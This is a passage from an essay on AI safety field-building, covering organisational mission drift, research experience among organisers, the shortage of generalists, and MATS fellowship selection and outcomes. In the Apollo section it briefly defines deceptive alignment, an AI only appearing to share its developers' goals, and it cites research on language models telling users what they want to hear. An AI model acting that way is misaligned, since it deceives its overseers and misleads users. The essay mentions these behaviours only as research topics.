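According to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, the foundation eventually had to face the question of what would happen to its volunteers' energy after the job was done. Before the foundation had an answer, Sills thought it would very likely adopt a new goal with "even more relevance" to American society than ending polio epidemics. Many volunteers already saw the foundation as a movement with its own ways of raising money and caring for patients, not just as a campaign against one disease. In 1958 it turned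 to birth defects, and later also to premature birth.

McCarthy and Zald cite the same case less warmly, saying that success against polio forced the foundation to find new goals "to justify continued organizational life". Both accounts can be true, since the staff had jobs to protect and sick babies needed help.

Whether the foundation should have closed depends on how much good its local chapters, regular donors and people who knew how to run medical research would have done without it. If it had dissolved, some of the money would have gone to other charities and some would not have been donated at all. Building a comparable network would have been expensive, so the decision to continue looks reasonable. An effective altruist might still object that the foundation looked for a cause that suited the organisation, whereas a donor starting afresh in 1958 would have looked for the cause where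 money did the most good.

The case also counts against one of Zald and Ash's conditions, at least when taken alone. Few organisations have had a more specific goal, yet this one didn't close. But it did have its own supporters, which Zald and Ash thought would keep an organisation alive.

### Later evidence

Some later studies found organisations that had recovered from drift. In *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000), Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman compared American union branches. Most had settled into serving existing members, but some had gone back to organising new workers with confrontational tactics. In those branches, a political crisis had brought in new leaders, some of whom had been activists outside the labour movement, and the national union had pushed for change. Under Michels's argument, such a recovery should not happen, because officials have no reason to let outsiders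 in.

The evidence on professional staff is mixed. Suzanne Staggenborg's 1988 study of American pro-choice organisations found that professional leaders tended to introduce formal structures, which helped the organisations last through unfavourable periods but also steered them towards conventional tactics such as lobbying. An organisation can evidently become more cautious and more durable without abandoning its cause.

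Foundations seem to influence movements mostly by choosing among existing organisations. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, in *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), found that foundation money for the American civil rights movement followed the growth of protest instead of causing it, and favoured moderate and professional organisations. That preference could change a movement's character even if no organisation altered its aims to please a donor.

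The best-known quantitative work on mission drift concerns microfinance, or small loans to poor people. Critics feared that lenders would move to richer customers, since one large loan costs less to manage than many small ones. Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm tested this in *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010) with eleven years of data on lenders in many countries. Average loans had not grown across the industry, and lending had not shifted towards cities. But lenders did tend to make larger loans when their average profits or costs rose, so the pressure the critics described was real. Loan size is a much better indicator of mission drift than anything available for AI safety, and nobody has done a comparable study of movement-building charities.

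Spending a lot of time on internal business is a common sign of drift, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Jasper and Duyvendak observe in *Players and Arenas* that protest groups almost always spend more time on activities such as making decisions and eating together than on dealing with the outside world, and they think this prepares the groups for outside work. A field-building organisation whose staff spend most of the week in meetings may therefore be quite normal.

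### Do movement-building charities fit the pattern?

The theories suggest three things to look for: intangible goals, funding that doesn't depend on results, and staff whose careers depend on the organisation.

AI safety field-builders have an intangible goal, whereas Giving What We Can at least counts donations. But safety researchers have the same intangible goal, so Warner and Havens's argument gives as much reason to expect drift in a research institute as in a course provider. Neither historical case supports their argument. The Townsend clubs drifted even though any member could tell that the $200 hadn't arrived. A fair test would compare many charities to see whether those with countable results close weak programmes more often.

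Outside funding fits field-building well, but it matters more whether funders can see the results and would stop paying if they were bad. GiveWell's budget target, for example, ties its size to the money it moves. Most AI safety field-builders rely on Coefficient Giving, and McCarthy and Zald noted that donors gain some control by withholding money when an organisation has no other source of funding. A single large funder can stop a programme that has drifted from its purpose faster than a million small donors could, but it has to notice the problem first, as Cotra did when she questioned 80,000 Hours' figures. If the funder is wrong about field-building in general, there is no other funder of its size to correct it.

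Funding can also shift a field towards fundraising without changing any organisation in it. Suppose two course providers start at the same size, and one spends 20% of its staff time on fundraising while the other spends 40%. If their budgets grow by 10% and 30% a year respectively, the second will have about 84% of the combined budget after ten years. The share of their combined staff time spent on fundraising will have risen from 30% to 37%, though neither provider has become more self-interested. The field also gets many more courses, so this drift is a serious loss only if the courses do little good.

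The effect of careers is harder to judge. Michels's officials couldn't return to the factory, and field-builders who want to go back to direct work face a milder version of the same problem. But many field-builders are young graduates who could earn more elsewhere, and someone whose organisation closes can usually look for work at another one. Their careers depend more on the field than on any one employer, which makes it easier to close a bad programme but gives field-builders as a group an interest in believing that the field should keep growing. One could test this by asking people who no longer earn their living from field-building whether it should get more money or less.

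Zald and Ash would add the condition that growth has stopped. AI safety is still growing, so the pressures that led the Townsend clubs to focus on sustaining themselves have hardly begun there. Giving What We Can came closer to meeting the condition when new pledges fell, but it then published Whitfield's much lower estimate of its impact, which is hard to explain as self-preservation.

### Does the chain still end in direct work?

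When Shah dismissed Club Club, he allowed for one exception, an organisation in the chain that changes direction drastically. The Townsend organisation did so, but over many years and in steps small enough to defend. A student group could go the same way. It might still hold popular meetings and intend to send people into research, with its chain intact on paper, while fewer members went into research each year.

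The polio foundation's change was just as drastic, and it ended in more direct work. So a change of direction doesn't show that a chain has failed, and Shah would be right to ask where the new direction leads.

Neither case shows how common such changes are. Sociologists wrote about these organisations because something striking had happened to them, and organisations that finish their work and close quietly attract fewer studies. The cases also didn't involve a chain of recruiters like Hurford's five steps, where even a small risk at each organisation adds up.

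An organisation that drifts from its purpose would do more harm if it were hard to replace. Students can still take an online course if their university group becomes a social club, but a field can't easily find another main funder.

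## Do movement-builders need experience of the direct work?

An organisation can stick to its purpose and still serve it badly if its staff don't understand the subject. Critics of field-building describe an able student who joins an AI safety group, turns out to be good at running it, and moves on to a job at a bigger programme without ever doing the work she recruits others for. She then has to judge which newcomers are promising and which research is worth their time. Other people in the field make a seemingly opposite complaint, that AI safety has far too few capable generalists (people who can run programmes, manage staff or start organisations) because nearly all its training goes to researchers.

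### What a movement learns from direct work

A reader of Shah's 2016 post added two meta traps to his list. The first was that a community may learn more by doing direct work, which might give better feedback, put members in touch with a wider range of outsiders and make them expert in something. The reader compared this with liberal arts colleges, which aim to teach general critical thinking but still require each student to choose a major. The second was that the most valuable skills and contacts may be specific to particular causes. A biology doctorate or a network of contacts in a health ministry takes years to acquire, and often people can get it only by doing the work.

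The reader asked whether, in ten years, the movement would rather have people who had spent the decade on meta work or a biologist, a computer scientist and a lawyer. Ten years later, AI safety organisations report trouble filling both senior research posts and posts for people who can run things. A decade of meta work has turned out to be more useful than the question implied, though it can't replace expertise in a field such as biology.

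The reader left open whether a community learns mainly through its existing members or by recruiting people who already know things. If recruiting works, an organiser with no expertise can recruit a biologist, but still has to tell a good biologist from a confident one and know what to ask of them. In *Jonas Vollmer's Shortform*, Vollmer wants organisers to think about the object level for this sort of reason. He finds the phrase "community building" too inward-looking and prefers "talent development", which at least prompts people to ask what the talent is for.

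### The case for having failed at research

In 2026 a field-builder who had moved into research made a more demanding argument. Newcomers to field-building usually work out how people enter the field and which jobs employers want to fill, then steer people towards those jobs. The critic thinks this leaves out tacit knowledge, the kind people can't fully put into words, such as a driver's feel for a car. In research it includes knowing what it is like to have a project fail, to spend a year on something you can't explain to anyone, or to try to get a strange idea taken seriously. The critic argues that people can only acquire this knowledge through experience, and that field-builders without it don't correct their mistakes because other people bear the consequences.

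The critic calls this a lack of "skin in the game", borrowing from the writer Nassim Taleb, who holds that people should bear the losses from their own decisions. But the critic conflates a claim about knowledge with a claim about incentives, and time spent doing research helps only with the first. Someone whose own project failed in 2023 may give better advice in 2026, but if the advice is bad, the student still loses two years, and the adviser would have to keep track of the student to feel the error.

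The claim about knowledge is plausible but probably too strong. The critic concedes that psychiatrists help people with illnesses they have never had, but argues that AI safety is odd enough that movement-builders need direct experience of it. The critic recommends six months of unusual research or, for anyone who wants to open an incubator, a year running an organisation. But the critic also describes spending about two years on work that respected colleagues couldn't make sense of, and six months would give only a little experience of that. Six months is also a sixth of the time left for someone who expects the decisive period to come in three years.

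The critic's examples of good practice are Principles of Intelligence and the Alignment of Complex Systems Group, which bring ideas from other disciplines into AI safety. Their founders did research themselves, so in the critic's view they could tell which outside researchers had good agendas. They broadened their programmes later. The critic works on similar agendas and admits to bias, so an outsider can't tell whether research experience improved the founders' judgement or whether the critic just agrees with it.

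### Set paths and uniformity

A related worry is that field-builders who can't judge research themselves will copy whatever route worked before. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, distinguished "normal science", in which researchers share methods and questions, from the confused period before they agree on any. In normal science a training pipeline makes sense because everyone knows what it should prepare people to do. The critic thinks AI safety hasn't reached that stage. If so, training every recruit the same way makes the field uniform before anyone knows which approach is right. Handing recruits to established mentors doesn't solve this, because many of them work at AI companies, which have their own reasons for preferring some topics.

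The critic supports this with a theorem by the social scientist Scott Page about guesses:

(error of the group's average)² = average of members' squared errors − variance of their guesses.

If the right answer is 10 and two people both guess 14, their average is off by 4. If they instead guess 6 and 14, each is still off by 4, but their average is exactly right. This requires the people who disagree to be equally accurate. If two people both correctly guess 10, replacing one of them with someone who guesses 30 adds variety but puts the average off by 10.

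Research also differs from guessing because nobody averages the results. One success may be enough, which is a better argument for variety than the theorem. Suppose five agendas each have an independent 20% chance of working, and each needs only one researcher. Spreading five researchers across them gives a 67% chance that at least one works. Putting all five on one agenda leaves the chance at 20%, unless the extra people improve its odds. A field-builder who wants this spread has to know which agendas really differ from one another, and which unfashionable ones have any chance of working.

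### The shortage of generalists

In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation announced the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists. They based their case for it on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior people. They said that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may draw hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. Aspiring researchers can progress from an introductory course to a bootcamp, a part-time project and then MATS, whereas aspiring generalists typically run a good student group and hope that a field-building organisation will hire them. They estimated that existing programmes for field-builders lead to only five to ten such hires a year.

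This lack of a career path into direct work helps explain the drift into field-building that the other critics dislike. A student who is good with people and projects finds few ways into a research institute or policy group, so she takes the field-building jobs that are available, one after another.

The two complaints also overlap in what employers mean by "qualified". Kairos and Constellation list the core requirements as general competence, strong commitment to the mission and meaningful knowledge of AI safety. So some of those hundreds of applicants may be excellent managers who know too little about AI safety. The figures don't show how many applicants fail each requirement. If most lack knowledge, a month of reading and conversation might fix a good part of the shortage, but a lack of competence would take much longer to fix.

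Participants in the residency were to spend their first weeks learning about the field and refining a proposal, then run their own project, such as a conference or a fund for computing costs. If 20 of them look for work and just over half find it, the programme will add as many generalists as the field had been gaining in a year. The organisers gave themselves 12 months after the programme to place most job-seekers, so nobody can fairly judge it before August 2027.

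An earlier and stronger complaint, from 2025, was that research programmes put people in the wrong jobs. By its count, there were only three full-time fellowships for non-researchers, and none accepted more than 2% of applicants. Research fellowships choose people for research ability, but some fellows later move into advocacy or management, where they may be using only their second-best skill. If research ability and skill at advocacy were unrelated, and a fellowship took the best 50 researchers out of 1,000 applicants, each of the ten best advocates would have only a 5% chance of getting in. The two skills are probably related, since both require intelligence and hard work, but the fellowship would still miss most of the ten.

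The complaint also cited a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, who most wanted people with skills in leadership, policy and the media. A reader objected that leadership and policy expertise aren't the same as management or communications, and that plenty of programmes already train people for policy.

The same reader, an experienced manager, disputed an example in which employers unfairly prefer a former MATS fellow to a professional manager with an MBA. This reader would also choose the fellow, because they had turned technical people into adequate managers before and doubted that the candidate with the MBA could learn enough to set technical priorities. A mathematician and former civil servant agreed, and recalled teaching mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruist organisation, all of whom dropped out. The person who had made the complaint said this had changed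 their mind. But the experienced manager also recalled four good hires whose commitment had been less obvious on paper, and reckoned that two or three of them might have been rejected if someone else had read their CVs. So even an employer who doesn't think the field is biased can miss good candidates who lack the credential.

### Who should found organisations?

Ryan Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, attributes much of the shortage to status. Kidd co-leads MATS, and he acknowledges that he has a conflict of interest and that the evidence is thin. He argues that founders get less pay and prestige than researchers, as 80,000 Hours also noted, and worse access to offices and advisers, so people who could start organisations do research instead. Applications to MATS are growing by 120% a year from mentors and 80% from fellows, but the number of researchers it places is growing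 by only 25%. At that rate the number would rise about sixfold in eight years. Kidd wants the field to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in that time, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year.

These figures show that demand for places exceeds supply, but not that a lack of founders is the cause. MATS may lack suitable mentors even though many people apply to mentor, or employers may lack the senior staff to supervise more recruits.

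Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, thought most of Kidd's arguments were weak. He believed the best organisations came from people who had also developed and published a good model of the problem. A business with a bad idea loses customers, but a safety charity has no such check, so Habryka wants founders who can see for themselves when they are going wrong. Another commenter similarly described "reluctant founders", researchers who see work that needs doing and build a team only because they can't do it alone. The commenter trusted people closer to this type more than those who set out to recruit large numbers of people, because those recruiters have little to guide them except funders, AI companies and local prestige.

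Many of the field's successful founders, including Shlegeris at Redwood and Hobbhahn at Apollo, work mostly on research. Kidd takes this as a sign that the field rewards only one kind of founder, while Habryka takes it to mean that founders need to understand research. Deciding between them would require knowing how many organisations each kind of founder had started and how many of those had failed.

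Nanda recommended spending some time in AI safety before founding anything in the field, because founders have nobody to defer to and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. He considered field-building somewhat less risky than research but still wanted founders to have strong connections and a sense of what will work. He could hardly think of an organisation that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Kidd answered that Nanda had written relatively few papers and done little mentoring when MATS first approached him, and had since become one of the field's most effective mentors. Kidd agreed that researchers should found research organisations, but he thought the relevant experience for field-building was in field-building, and gave as examples people who had first run university groups or worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

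### Which jobs need judgement about the subject?

The requirement makes more sense for some jobs than for others. Kairos and Constellation separate "hard" operations, such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft" operations, such as managing programmes and talent. They think an experienced professional who knows little about AI safety is usually good enough for hard operations, but they want people in soft operations to understand the field well enough to notice opportunities that an outsider would miss. They therefore concede a good deal to the first complaint, although they don't ask for research experience.

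*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* says that field-building suits people who are enterprising, socially skilled, strong at operations and able to communicate well about the subject. Bergal thinks that programmes and events depend mainly on the first three traits, and that written or video content depends more on the last. Rachel Weinberg's experience with events fits this view. Weinberg, who founded The Curve, took a semester off to study AI safety, decided that she wasn't interested in research and worked as a web developer. She had learned to run events by helping with retreats and with a conference that lost its venue at the last minute. Organisers of an event like hers still need some knowledge of who is worth hearing to put together a good guest list, but they can ask for advice on that.

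The case is different for programmes that must choose among many applicants. According to Kidd, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Suppose applicants' true promise follows a bell curve, and selectors' ratings correlate with it at 0.5 (fairly good judgement) or 0.25 (poor judgement). The table gives the average promise of those accepted, in standard deviations above the average applicant.

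| Correlation between rating and promise | 33% accepted | 4.3% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Good judgement is worth almost twice as much at the lower acceptance rate. The table also shows why a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that fellows are improving. If the programme became more selective but its ratings became half as informative, fellows would be no further above the average applicant than before.

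Habryka fears that something like this has happened. As a programme gains prestige, it attracts people who study how to get in, and he thinks the typical MATS fellow has become weaker. Kidd disagrees and says that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test have all risen. They also disagree about what a fellow should be good at. Kidd accepts that mentors increasingly care mainly about carrying out experiments well, and welcomes it, while Habryka cares much more about whether fellows understand why AI might be dangerous. Better tests can't settle this second disagreement, because someone has to decide what to test for before designing them.

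MATS leaves much of this judgement to others. A committee that includes experts helps it choose mentors, and MATS also picks some mentors to widen the range of research. One critic thought the programme had dropped mentors who worked on the real problems, and he didn't accept that deferring to a committee excused this. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two people, and that the decision had drawn on experts in their areas and on feedback from past fellows. He granted that choosing the committee inevitably involves some bias. The same critic called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had come across. A programme can evidently run very well without its staff being the best judges of research, but they still need to know whose judgement to rely on.

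Grantmakers can't rely on outside experts as much, because many of those experts also apply to them for money. Habryka believes that Open Philanthropy's community-building grants suffered badly from a poor understanding of AI. Kidd doesn't think Open Philanthropy lacked researchers, and names Cotra among several staff and affiliates whose work informed its grants. Curricula fall somewhere in between. An organiser should ask a researcher to check her reading list, which might take an afternoon, because a useless five-hour reading wastes 5,000 hours if a thousand students do it.

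### The way into field-building and back

Habryka also complained that almost nobody on MATS's staff was a great researcher or even tried to do the kind of work the programme teaches. The careers Bergal describes qualify this a little. Kidd did a physics doctorate and then a research project at MATS under the alignment researcher John Wentworth. During the project, he sent one of the organisers a document on how he would improve the programme, and they invited him to join the team. He says the time the project gave him to think and read was crucial when he later expanded MATS. But when he ranked seven influences on his career, he put the research project last and his university group first, partly because it gave him experience managing projects. What shaped his career isn't quite the same as what made him good at the job, but his ranking doesn't suggest that research was essential preparation.

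Gabriel Wu moved in the opposite direction, from community building to research. He attended a research bootcamp and arranged an internship at Redwood, became director of Harvard's AI safety group, then worked with the Alignment Research Center and joined OpenAI to do alignment research. Leading the group evidently didn't keep him out of research. But he was a student at the time and had kept up his technical training, so his case is weak evidence about someone who leaves research at 30 and spends five years running a fellowship. One commenter on Bergal's essay thought that people above a certain level of ability are wrong to fear that they couldn't return to research. If that is true, it helps only those who can tell whether they are above that level, and research still advances while they are away.

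### Dividing the work

Researchers can avoid that problem by doing field-building only part-time, as Greenblatt recommends. They would then have a stake in direct work, which Hurford also wanted donors to have. Shlegeris encourages Redwood's staff to do some field-building and plans to do a good deal himself. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood, told Bergal that he probably owes his job to a conversation with Shlegeris at a student retreat. Even if only one weekend retreat in twenty led to such a hire, a researcher would spend 40 days to gain a colleague for years.

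Researchers who help run a programme part-time lose the least research time when they do only the work that needs their knowledge. Suppose a programme takes 2,000 hours a year to run, of which 300 go on choosing mentors, reading the strongest applications and checking the curriculum. Six researchers could cover those 300 hours with 50 hours each, and a good generalist could do the other 1,700. If one researcher did everything, she would have no time for research that year. A commenter on Bergal's essay proposed a similar division for courses. An expert would supply the knowledge and decide what matters, while volunteers, AI tools and people experienced in running courses would do the rest.

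The arrangement does need the generalist, because without her the researchers end up booking rooms, or the programme lapses whenever they have a paper due. Shlegeris admits that he is more drawn to new intellectual work than is best for Redwood, and he thinks MATS has more trouble hiring than it should because the field undervalues field-building. Researchers like him will probably let field-building slip first when they are busy, unless somebody pays them for the hours and expects them to turn up. They may also favour applicants who want to work on their own agendas, so a programme that relies on six researchers should look for six who disagree with one another.

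## Do fellowships that produce research avoid the problem?

In a recruitment course, students spend some weeks reading and discussing papers, and the organiser hopes that a few will do safety research later. A research fellow starts a project during the programme, under a researcher who knows the subject and can usually tell within months whether the work is any good. Even if every fellow then left the field, the programme would have produced some research. It also doesn't have to switch from growth to direct work later, a change Kaufman thought would fail, because every cohort already does direct work.

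The research alone probably doesn't justify the cost, though. MATS took about 100 fellows at a time in 2025, for 12 weeks each, or about 25 years of work per cohort. Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, which comes to about $163,000 for a year of work. That would be reasonable if fellows were as productive as experienced researchers. If they are a third as productive, which seems more likely for people who are still learning, the same amount of research costs almost $500,000. A funder who wanted only papers might do better to hire researchers. So the value of a fellowship, like that of a course, depends on what people do afterwards and what they would have done without it.

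### MATS step by step

Applicants to MATS choose one or more of seven tracks, which range from machine-learning experiments to biosecurity. They describe their background and take a 20-minute reasoning test. On the experimental track, those who pass this stage also take tests of research taste and technical skill. Applicants then apply to and rank streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors read the applications, often hold interviews or set a trial task, and rank the applicants. MATS uses both sets of rankings to decide who gets an offer.

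This leaves the final judgement to people who do the research, but they see only some of the applicants. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. A language model screened and scored their materials, about 600 reached the mentors, and about 120 received offers. These numbers come from an analysis of selection data by MATS (2026), which also compared applications from earlier cohorts with mentors' later ratings. The applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in ratings, equivalent to a correlation of at most about 0.5, so selection is informative but misses a lot.

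Scores on a coding test predicted fairly well who got into MATS, but among those admitted they had no relation to mentors' ratings. This may be partly because most of those admitted had done well on the test, so their scores varied little. Kidd's reply to Habryka relied partly on rising coding scores and mentor ratings, but the analysis found that the ratings stayed flat over four cohorts, at 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10. This removes some of the evidence against Habryka's claim of a decline, but it doesn't prove him right, because mentors may have raised their standards as the fellows improved.

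The analysis recommended dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. The winter 2027 application still includes a coding assessment of three to five hours, though it may be a different test. Few field-builders could run such an analysis, because most have no supervisor who has watched each participant work for three months.

The fellowship lasts 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London. MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month, covers their housing, meals and computing, and gives them a research manager as well as a mentor. Mentor and fellow develop the research direction together, and MATS's *Summer 2026* says fellows become more independent over the programme. In an earlier funding appeal, MATS said that fellows had to submit a research plan after a month, naming the danger their project addressed and explaining how the work would help. This requirement makes fellows defend the chain of impact for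 each project, much as Hurford wanted donors to do for each plan. According to MATS, alumni gave these plans a median score of 76 out of 100 in the winter of 2023–24.

Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and more than 80% of applicants get one. The extension pays $7,680 a month, or $46,000 to $92,000 in total, so a fellow who stays on can cost two or three times Kidd's figure.

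Much of the publishing seems to happen during or after the extension. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that in the fifth to seventh cohorts, 59 of the 95 fellows who did only the main programme had at least one publication (62%), compared with 87 of the 104 who did an extension (84%). MATS chose the second group partly for their promise, so the extension can't explain the whole difference. Publications also tend to take longer to appear than the 12 weeks of the programme. Only 12 of the 87 fellows in the ninth cohort had a recorded publication after about six months.

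MATS tracks its alumni through surveys and a database of their papers. In a review of the summer 2023 programme, MATS staff said that a fellow's research and career were difficult to evaluate until 3 to 12 months after the programme ended. They also thought it plausible that between one and five fellows accounted for most of the impact of a cohort of about 60. If so, the share of alumni working in safety is a poor measure of the programme's impact, because it counts all alumni equally.

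### Cheaper programmes and company programmes

SPAR, which Kairos runs, is remote, can be done part-time and pays no stipend. In late 2025 it accepted about 300 people, roughly three times as many as MATS. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd bet that the average SPAR participant had significantly less research impact than the average MATS fellow, but he acknowledged that other differences might explain the gap and suggested following both groups over time. SPAR wouldn't need to match MATS's average to be the better use of money. A student who turns out to be unsuited to research also gives up less in SPAR, since she can continue her degree while she finds out.

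AI Safety Camp is also mostly remote and part-time, and puts newcomers in small teams to work on a proposed project. At $30,000 per researcher it looks cheaper than MATS, but Holton, who evaluated the camp for the consultancy Arb Research, agreed that nobody can cleanly compare the two, because many campers go on to MATS. If the camp persuades someone to try research and MATS makes her good at it, both programmes will count her, and the field might lose her if either closed. Holton also thought the field's capacity to absorb people depended largely on good research leads. If so, an extra place at either programme is worth little unless someone has a good project for the participant.

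GovAI, an AI governance research institute, gives fellows more freedom. Participants in its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* spend three months on a project of their choice, so their work depends more on their own judgement and less on whether a mentor has picked the right agenda.

Anthropic, by contrast, runs a company fellowship in which outsiders do safety research for several months under its staff. The company sees their work directly, so it quickly learns whether they can do the job, and it can hire the people it likes. But it also decides which topics to support, and some conclusions would be unwelcome. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee recalls that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and says this affected which projects people were willing to start. A fellow who hopes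 to be hired by the company has even more reason to be careful.

### Where the fellows went

MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* gives the most recent totals. The table's earlier rows come from Kidd and a MATS call for applications.

| | Participants | Papers | Citations | h-index | Alumni in safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 120+ | not given | 37 | 80% |
| Early 2026 | 500+ | 160+ | 7,800+ | 40 | about 80% |
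| September 2026 | 631 | 220+ | 19,000+ | 59 | 75% |

An h-index of 59 means that 59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each. Citations more than doubled within a year, but most of them probably went to older papers, so the increase is weak evidence about recent fellows.

People have also said that 78% of alumni work in safety. That figure comes from a 2024 MATS survey, in which 49% of respondents had a job or internship in alignment and 29% did alignment research independently. Only 72 alumni replied, or 46% of those from the first four programmes. If none of the others worked in safety, the true share was about 36%, and if all of them did, about 90%. The newer figure of 75% covers everyone who finished before 2026.

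Fellows who are counted as working in AI safety don't necessarily have jobs in it. MATS reported that 61% of the fellows in its spring 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months. But only 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research and 22% were doing PhDs. Another 17% had not found employment by December 2024. New researchers often need a year or two before anyone hires them, and a PhD may be the best way to spend that time.

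A fellowship can also train people who then make AI more powerful. In the 2024 survey, one respondent (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities. In late 2025, Kidd said about 2% of alumni were doing such work at frontier companies. He has since said that data tracking alumni careers over time show eight people in safety roles for every one in capabilities. If that ratio applies to the 75% of alumni in safety, about 9% work on capabilities. The people who answered the survey were probably more committed to safety than those who didn't, and some will have changed jobs since.

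Whether 8:1 is a good ratio depends on how much harm a capabilities researcher does. Far more people work on capabilities than on safety, so an extra capabilities researcher probably makes less difference, and Kidd thinks one safety researcher could offset about a hundred capabilities researchers. On the simplest accounting, MATS does net harm only if each alumnus in capabilities does more than eight times as much harm as one in safety does good. Some critics would say that much safety work at AI companies also speeds up development, and about 22% of alumni were doing safety work at for-profit companies when Kidd gave his 2% figure.

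A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* had helped recruit for MIRI at workshops. Their clearest effect on anyone was that someone left a job outside machine learning and went to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter blamed this partly on how little recruiters know about the people they influence. Fellowships have some advantage here, because a mentor who has worked with someone for three months knows far more about their aims than a person who talked to them at a workshop.

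### Apollo, and two ways to get more research

About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an AI safety organisation or team, and together they have started more than 30 initiatives. The best documented is Apollo Research, co-founded by Marius Hobbhahn. In his first week at university, in 2015, someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He studied machine learning so that he could work on safety, and by 2022 he was doing safety research alongside his PhD with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He paused the PhD and joined MATS in early 2023. There he concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only appears to share its developers' goals, and that nobody was building tests for it.

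MATS therefore didn't recruit Hobbhahn to the field, but it helped him find co-founders. In his testimonial for MATS, he explains that founders need to know and trust one another, and that people with similar research plans who are also good to work with are hard to find. At MATS, people could watch each other's research progress for months without committing to anything. Neither a grant for working alone nor a reading course could have provided that.

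But Hobbhahn also credits others. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he says personal grants removed his worries about money and a stable career, his mentor Evan Hubinger and others encouraged him to try, and philanthropists supplied the starting capital. Apollo might not exist without the donors either. MATS, the donors and perhaps the Long-Term Future Fund could each claim all of Apollo as their counterfactual impact, just as the five organisations that helped Shah's Alice could each claim all of hers. The founder of Timaeus, another research group that came out of MATS, made a smaller claim in the 2024 survey. He thought something like its agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

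Shlegeris sees MATS and his own organisation, Redwood, as two approaches to getting more technical safety research done. Redwood employs researchers, and its leaders spend much of their time thinking about what those researchers should work on, while MATS brings in newcomers and spreads them across many mentors with different agendas. Shlegeris finds it very unclear which approach is better. He credits MATS with a part in "a huge amount of AI safety research that I'm happy exists", and thinks any rule of thumb that would have told people not to work at MATS in its early days has turned out to be wrong.

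This is useful evidence because Shlegeris is judging the research itself, not counting papers, and because he runs the other organisation. However, Redwood also benefits from MATS. Adam Kaufman did his MATS fellowship at Redwood and stayed on as an employee, and other fellows have worked on Redwood's agenda with Shlegeris as their mentor. Some of the research that counts in MATS's favour therefore depended on Redwood's supervision, and a field that consisted only of fellowships would soon run out of mentors.

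It would be hard for a programme like this to become Club Club while most of its fellows do research. But MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders, arguing that the main bottleneck in AI safety is increasingly organisational. Former MATS staff have also relaunched Constellation's Astra Fellowship. If graduates of the new track mainly set up more fellowships, the track will add back steps between MATS and its impact that the programme's design had removed. That may be worth doing, given the shortage of people who can run organisations, but MATS would then need to report the track's results separately, because papers and citations don't measure how good the new organisations are.

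### Papers as a proxy metric

A paper is a better proxy for safety than a course completion because strangers can read it and find mistakes, but it is still a proxy. *Two Buckets*, an essay by someone who helps run the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, argues that publishing has become too easy. AI safety has so little established research that someone can spend a few months on an obvious gap and have a decent chance of getting a paper into a leading conference. The essay says that many people therefore continue with work they don't expect to succeed, and that field-builders shouldn't necessarily aim for papers and career switches.

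The programme's own numbers partly support this. In the 2024 survey, 68% of alumni had published alignment research, but the most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong. MATS's citation counts also include work in which its fellows were a small minority. One featured paper, on why language models tell users what they want to hear, has 19 authors, and MATS separately names only one, apparently its fellow. MATS can fairly list such a paper, and the fellow may have done much of the work, but a total of 19,000 citations doesn't show how much MATS contributed.

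Fellows have good reason to choose projects they can publish, because their careers benefit most from work that other people can easily assess, even if their mentors would rather they spent the time thinking. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. One mentor, in the discussion of Kidd's essay, thought most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session were fairly shallow. This mentor had once spent a three-month internship mostly thinking about AI safety, producing only a few blog posts, and believed this had led to deeper thinking later. For a recent cohort, the mentor chose people who seemed happy to think for three months without feeling pressure to produce anything.

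Few mentors seem to offer this. An applicant with no technical background said most mentors wanted to test specific hypotheses, and it was very hard to find one with room for someone who needed to think first. MATS has launched a residency of 6 to 24 months for problems that take years of sustained work. This should relieve some of the pressure, but only for the few who get in.

*Two Buckets* proposes another solution, in which a few people with deep views about the risks set the direction and technically excellent people carry it out without needing to study the arguments. Its author used to be shocked when clever people on expensive programmes couldn't explain why their work mattered, but now thinks this is acceptable. Many laboratories divide work this way, but the approach depends on the people at the top choosing well, and a fellow who doesn't know why her project matters is unlikely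 to notice if they haven't.

### One circle

Transformer argues that AI safety has too few outsiders to notice such mistakes. Its researchers have built their own system of training, funding and publication outside the universities, and they often work, live and socialise with the people who fund and employ them. Reviewing at machine-learning conferences is slow and often poor, so many researchers post their work online and rely on comments from people they already know. According to Transformer, a few ideas can therefore dominate the field without enough scrutiny. It names MATS as one of the programmes that depend on a small circle of donors.

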